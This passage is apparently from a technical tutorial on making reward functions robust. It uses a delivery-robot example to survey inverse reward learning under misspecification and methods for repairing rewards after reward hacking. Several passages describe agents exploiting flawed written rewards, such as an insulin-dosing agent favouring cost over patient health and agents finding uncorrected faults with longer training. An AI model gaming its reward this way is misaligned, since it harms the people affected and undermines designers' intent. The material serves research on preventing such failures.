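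When the error behaves like an ordinary distance, choosing the centre at best halves the worst-case error of an arbitrary choice. The gain can be larger when the reward is used to train an agent and the error is regret. Suppose the robot's demonstrator takes the detour and $c$ is known to be 0.5. The feasible set then contains every $w$ from the tie at 2.48 upwards. A robot trained at the tie may break the vase, giving a regret of 2.52 if the true penalty is 5. A robot trained on any higher penalty takes the detour, which has no regret under any reward in the set, so its worst-case error is zero.

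Lazzati and Metelli also use the worst-case error to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. In a small simulated road with three kinds of object, they asked how much better one policy was than another, given six pieces of feedback. The true difference was 0.39. The feasible rewards allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the midpoint of 0.20 was a fair estimate, but its worst-case error was 0.82. A cautious designer could have seen from this range, without knowing the true reward, that the feedback didn't settle which policy was better.

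### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

These guarantees require the true reward to be in the feasible set, which depends on having the right model of how the demonstrator's behaviour follows from the reward. The usual models assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or optimally with some random noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens if the model is nearly right. They measure the error in the inferred reward with a STARC distance, scaled to a maximum of 1.

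They prove that for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an error in the inferred reward arbitrarily close to 1. This can happen when the demonstrator is almost indifferent between plans. Suppose a demonstrator chooses among the robot's three plans with probabilities proportional to $e^{J}$, where $J$ is a plan's return. The demonstrator takes the detour 33.4 per cent of the time if the reward is a thousandth of the intended one, and 33.2 per cent of the time if it is a thousandth of the exact opposite. An observer would need well over 100,000 trips to tell these opposite rewards apart reliably.

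An equally small error in the assumed discount factor can be serious. Suppose an optimal demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.9. With a discount of 0.9, adding potential shaping to the reward doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so the learner may return the intended reward plus shaping with a potential of 200 at every state before delivery. If the designer trains a robot on that reward with the correct discount of 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels. It subtracts 202 from the shortcut's return and 205.5 from the detour's, so the robot takes the shortcut. Skalse and Abate prove that however close the two discount factors are, no bound below 0.5 on the error can be guaranteed. An error of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

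The same is true of the assumed transition function. The reward that adds 100 for a broken vase and subtracts 26.25 for an intact one averages −1 per crossing if the robot breaks the vase 20 per cent of the time. At 21 per cent it averages +0.26, so the penalty becomes a bonus. By contrast, a wrong estimate of how noisy the demonstrator's choices are does no damage, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect how that reward ranks policies.

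The theorems are about worst cases, and the ones here look odd. A designer would probably reject a reward of about −190 for delivering a parcel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the family of rewards might exclude such cases, although the restricted family must still contain the true reward. STARC is also a stricter standard than many designers need, because it compares how two rewards rank all policies. Someone who only wants the robot to take the detour doesn't care whether the inferred penalty is 5 or 50. The results are most worrying for someone who wants to know what a person values, or who plans to use the inferred reward in a new environment.

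### Repairing a reward after watching it fail

If a designer can see her agent misbehave, she can correct the reward instead of starting again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The method trains an agent on the current reward, then has a person compare the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. It fits the reward correction to all the comparisons so far and trains again.

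The comparisons alone don't determine the correction. With $w = 2$, the written reward puts the shortcut 0.48 ahead, but a person who sees both plans prefers the detour. The correction could either raise the detour's return or lower the shortcut's by more than 0.48. The method favours lowering the return of the rejected trajectory, on the grounds that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. It also favours leaving the written reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Both preferences weaken as evidence accumulates, in case the written reward was instead too low for good behaviour.

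The choice of reference policy can matter a great deal. If the reference robot stays put, the person prefers the shortcut, because a delivery with a broken vase is still worth 3.05 under the intended reward. The written reward also ranks the shortcut higher, so this comparison gives no reason to change it. This is consistent with the paper's proof that, in the version it tests, once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free comparisons based on regret.

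The paper tests the method on four problems where the written reward led to bad behaviour: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling motorway traffic and watering a grid of tomato plants. Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four. After the first round of comparisons, no competing method did significantly better, and in every problem except traffic, the method significantly outperformed each competitor in at least one round. Fitting the correction in the standard way instead made results less stable and lowered returns. A random reference policy also worked, so the robot's trouble with an idle reference isn't inevitable.

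These results come from three seeds per method, and a computer generated the comparisons from the true reward. People would be less consistent, especially when judging thousands of insulin doses at once.

In the insulin problem, the written reward put saving money ahead of the patient's health. The repaired reward corrected this, but performance still declined when agents trained for much longer, which didn't happen in the traffic and pandemic problems. This may be because the comparisons covered only agents with the usual amount of training, so an agent that trained for longer could find faults that nobody had corrected.

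### The same mistake under each method

Suppose the robot's designer means $w = 5$ but writes $w = 2$, with the right $c$. The methods respond very differently.

The margin at $w = 2$ is only 0.26, so a small change would alter the robot's behaviour. She can't tell from the margin which side of the boundary she should be on. Lowering $w$ to 0 would widen the margin, but the robot would then break the vase even more reliably. Margins therefore suit a designer who already knows which behaviour she wants.

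Minimax regret limits the loss if the designer's range includes the true value. With a range of 1 to 5, regret stays within the cap of 0.93. If she uses a range of 1 to 2, the robot always takes the shortcut, and the calculated regret is zero but the actual regret is 2.52. The method suits a designer who can justify the limits of her range and has few enough non-dominated policies to compute.

Inverse reward design would reinforce the mistake, because it assumes that the written reward worked where she first used it. It is better suited to a reward that has worked in one environment and will be used in another. Learning from demonstrations avoids the written number, but it needs a good model of the demonstrator.

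A single comparison between the shortcut and the detour would reveal the mistake, so repair is the best of these methods for an error that has already been observed. But someone first has to let the robot break a vase, or have a simulator accurate enough to show that it would. Nobody can try out a bad treatment policy in intensive care, so a designer there has to rely on methods that work in advance.

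She can also combine them by first repairing a reward, then measuring its margin, retraining with new seeds and a longer budget, and checking how much further the weights can move before behaviour changes.

### What to report

A claim that a reward function is robust means little unless the reader knows which errors the function tolerates. The table lists what to report, using the delivery robot as an example.

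| Item | What to state | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Which parts of the reward could vary | $w$ and $c$, with the delivery reward fixed at 10 |
| Standard | The intended reward, environment and discount | $w = 5$, $c = 0.5$; four-move detour open; discount 0.9 |
| Tolerance | The regret that still counts as acceptable | 1, or 18% of the best return |
| Distance | How errors are measured, and the margin | Straight-line distance in the plane of $c$ and $w$; margin 1.37 |
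| Seeds | The learner, its training budget, and the number of runs and their spread | None, because the solution is exact |
| Nearest behavioural change | Where behaviour first changes, what the agent does there, and the regret | Beyond $c = 1.65$, $w = 4.25$ the robot breaks the vase; regret 2.52 |

The last row is needed because two robots can have the same margin even if one would switch to a slightly longer detour and the other would break a vase. If the nearest change in behaviour is harmless, the report should also give the distance to the nearest change that exceeds the tolerance.
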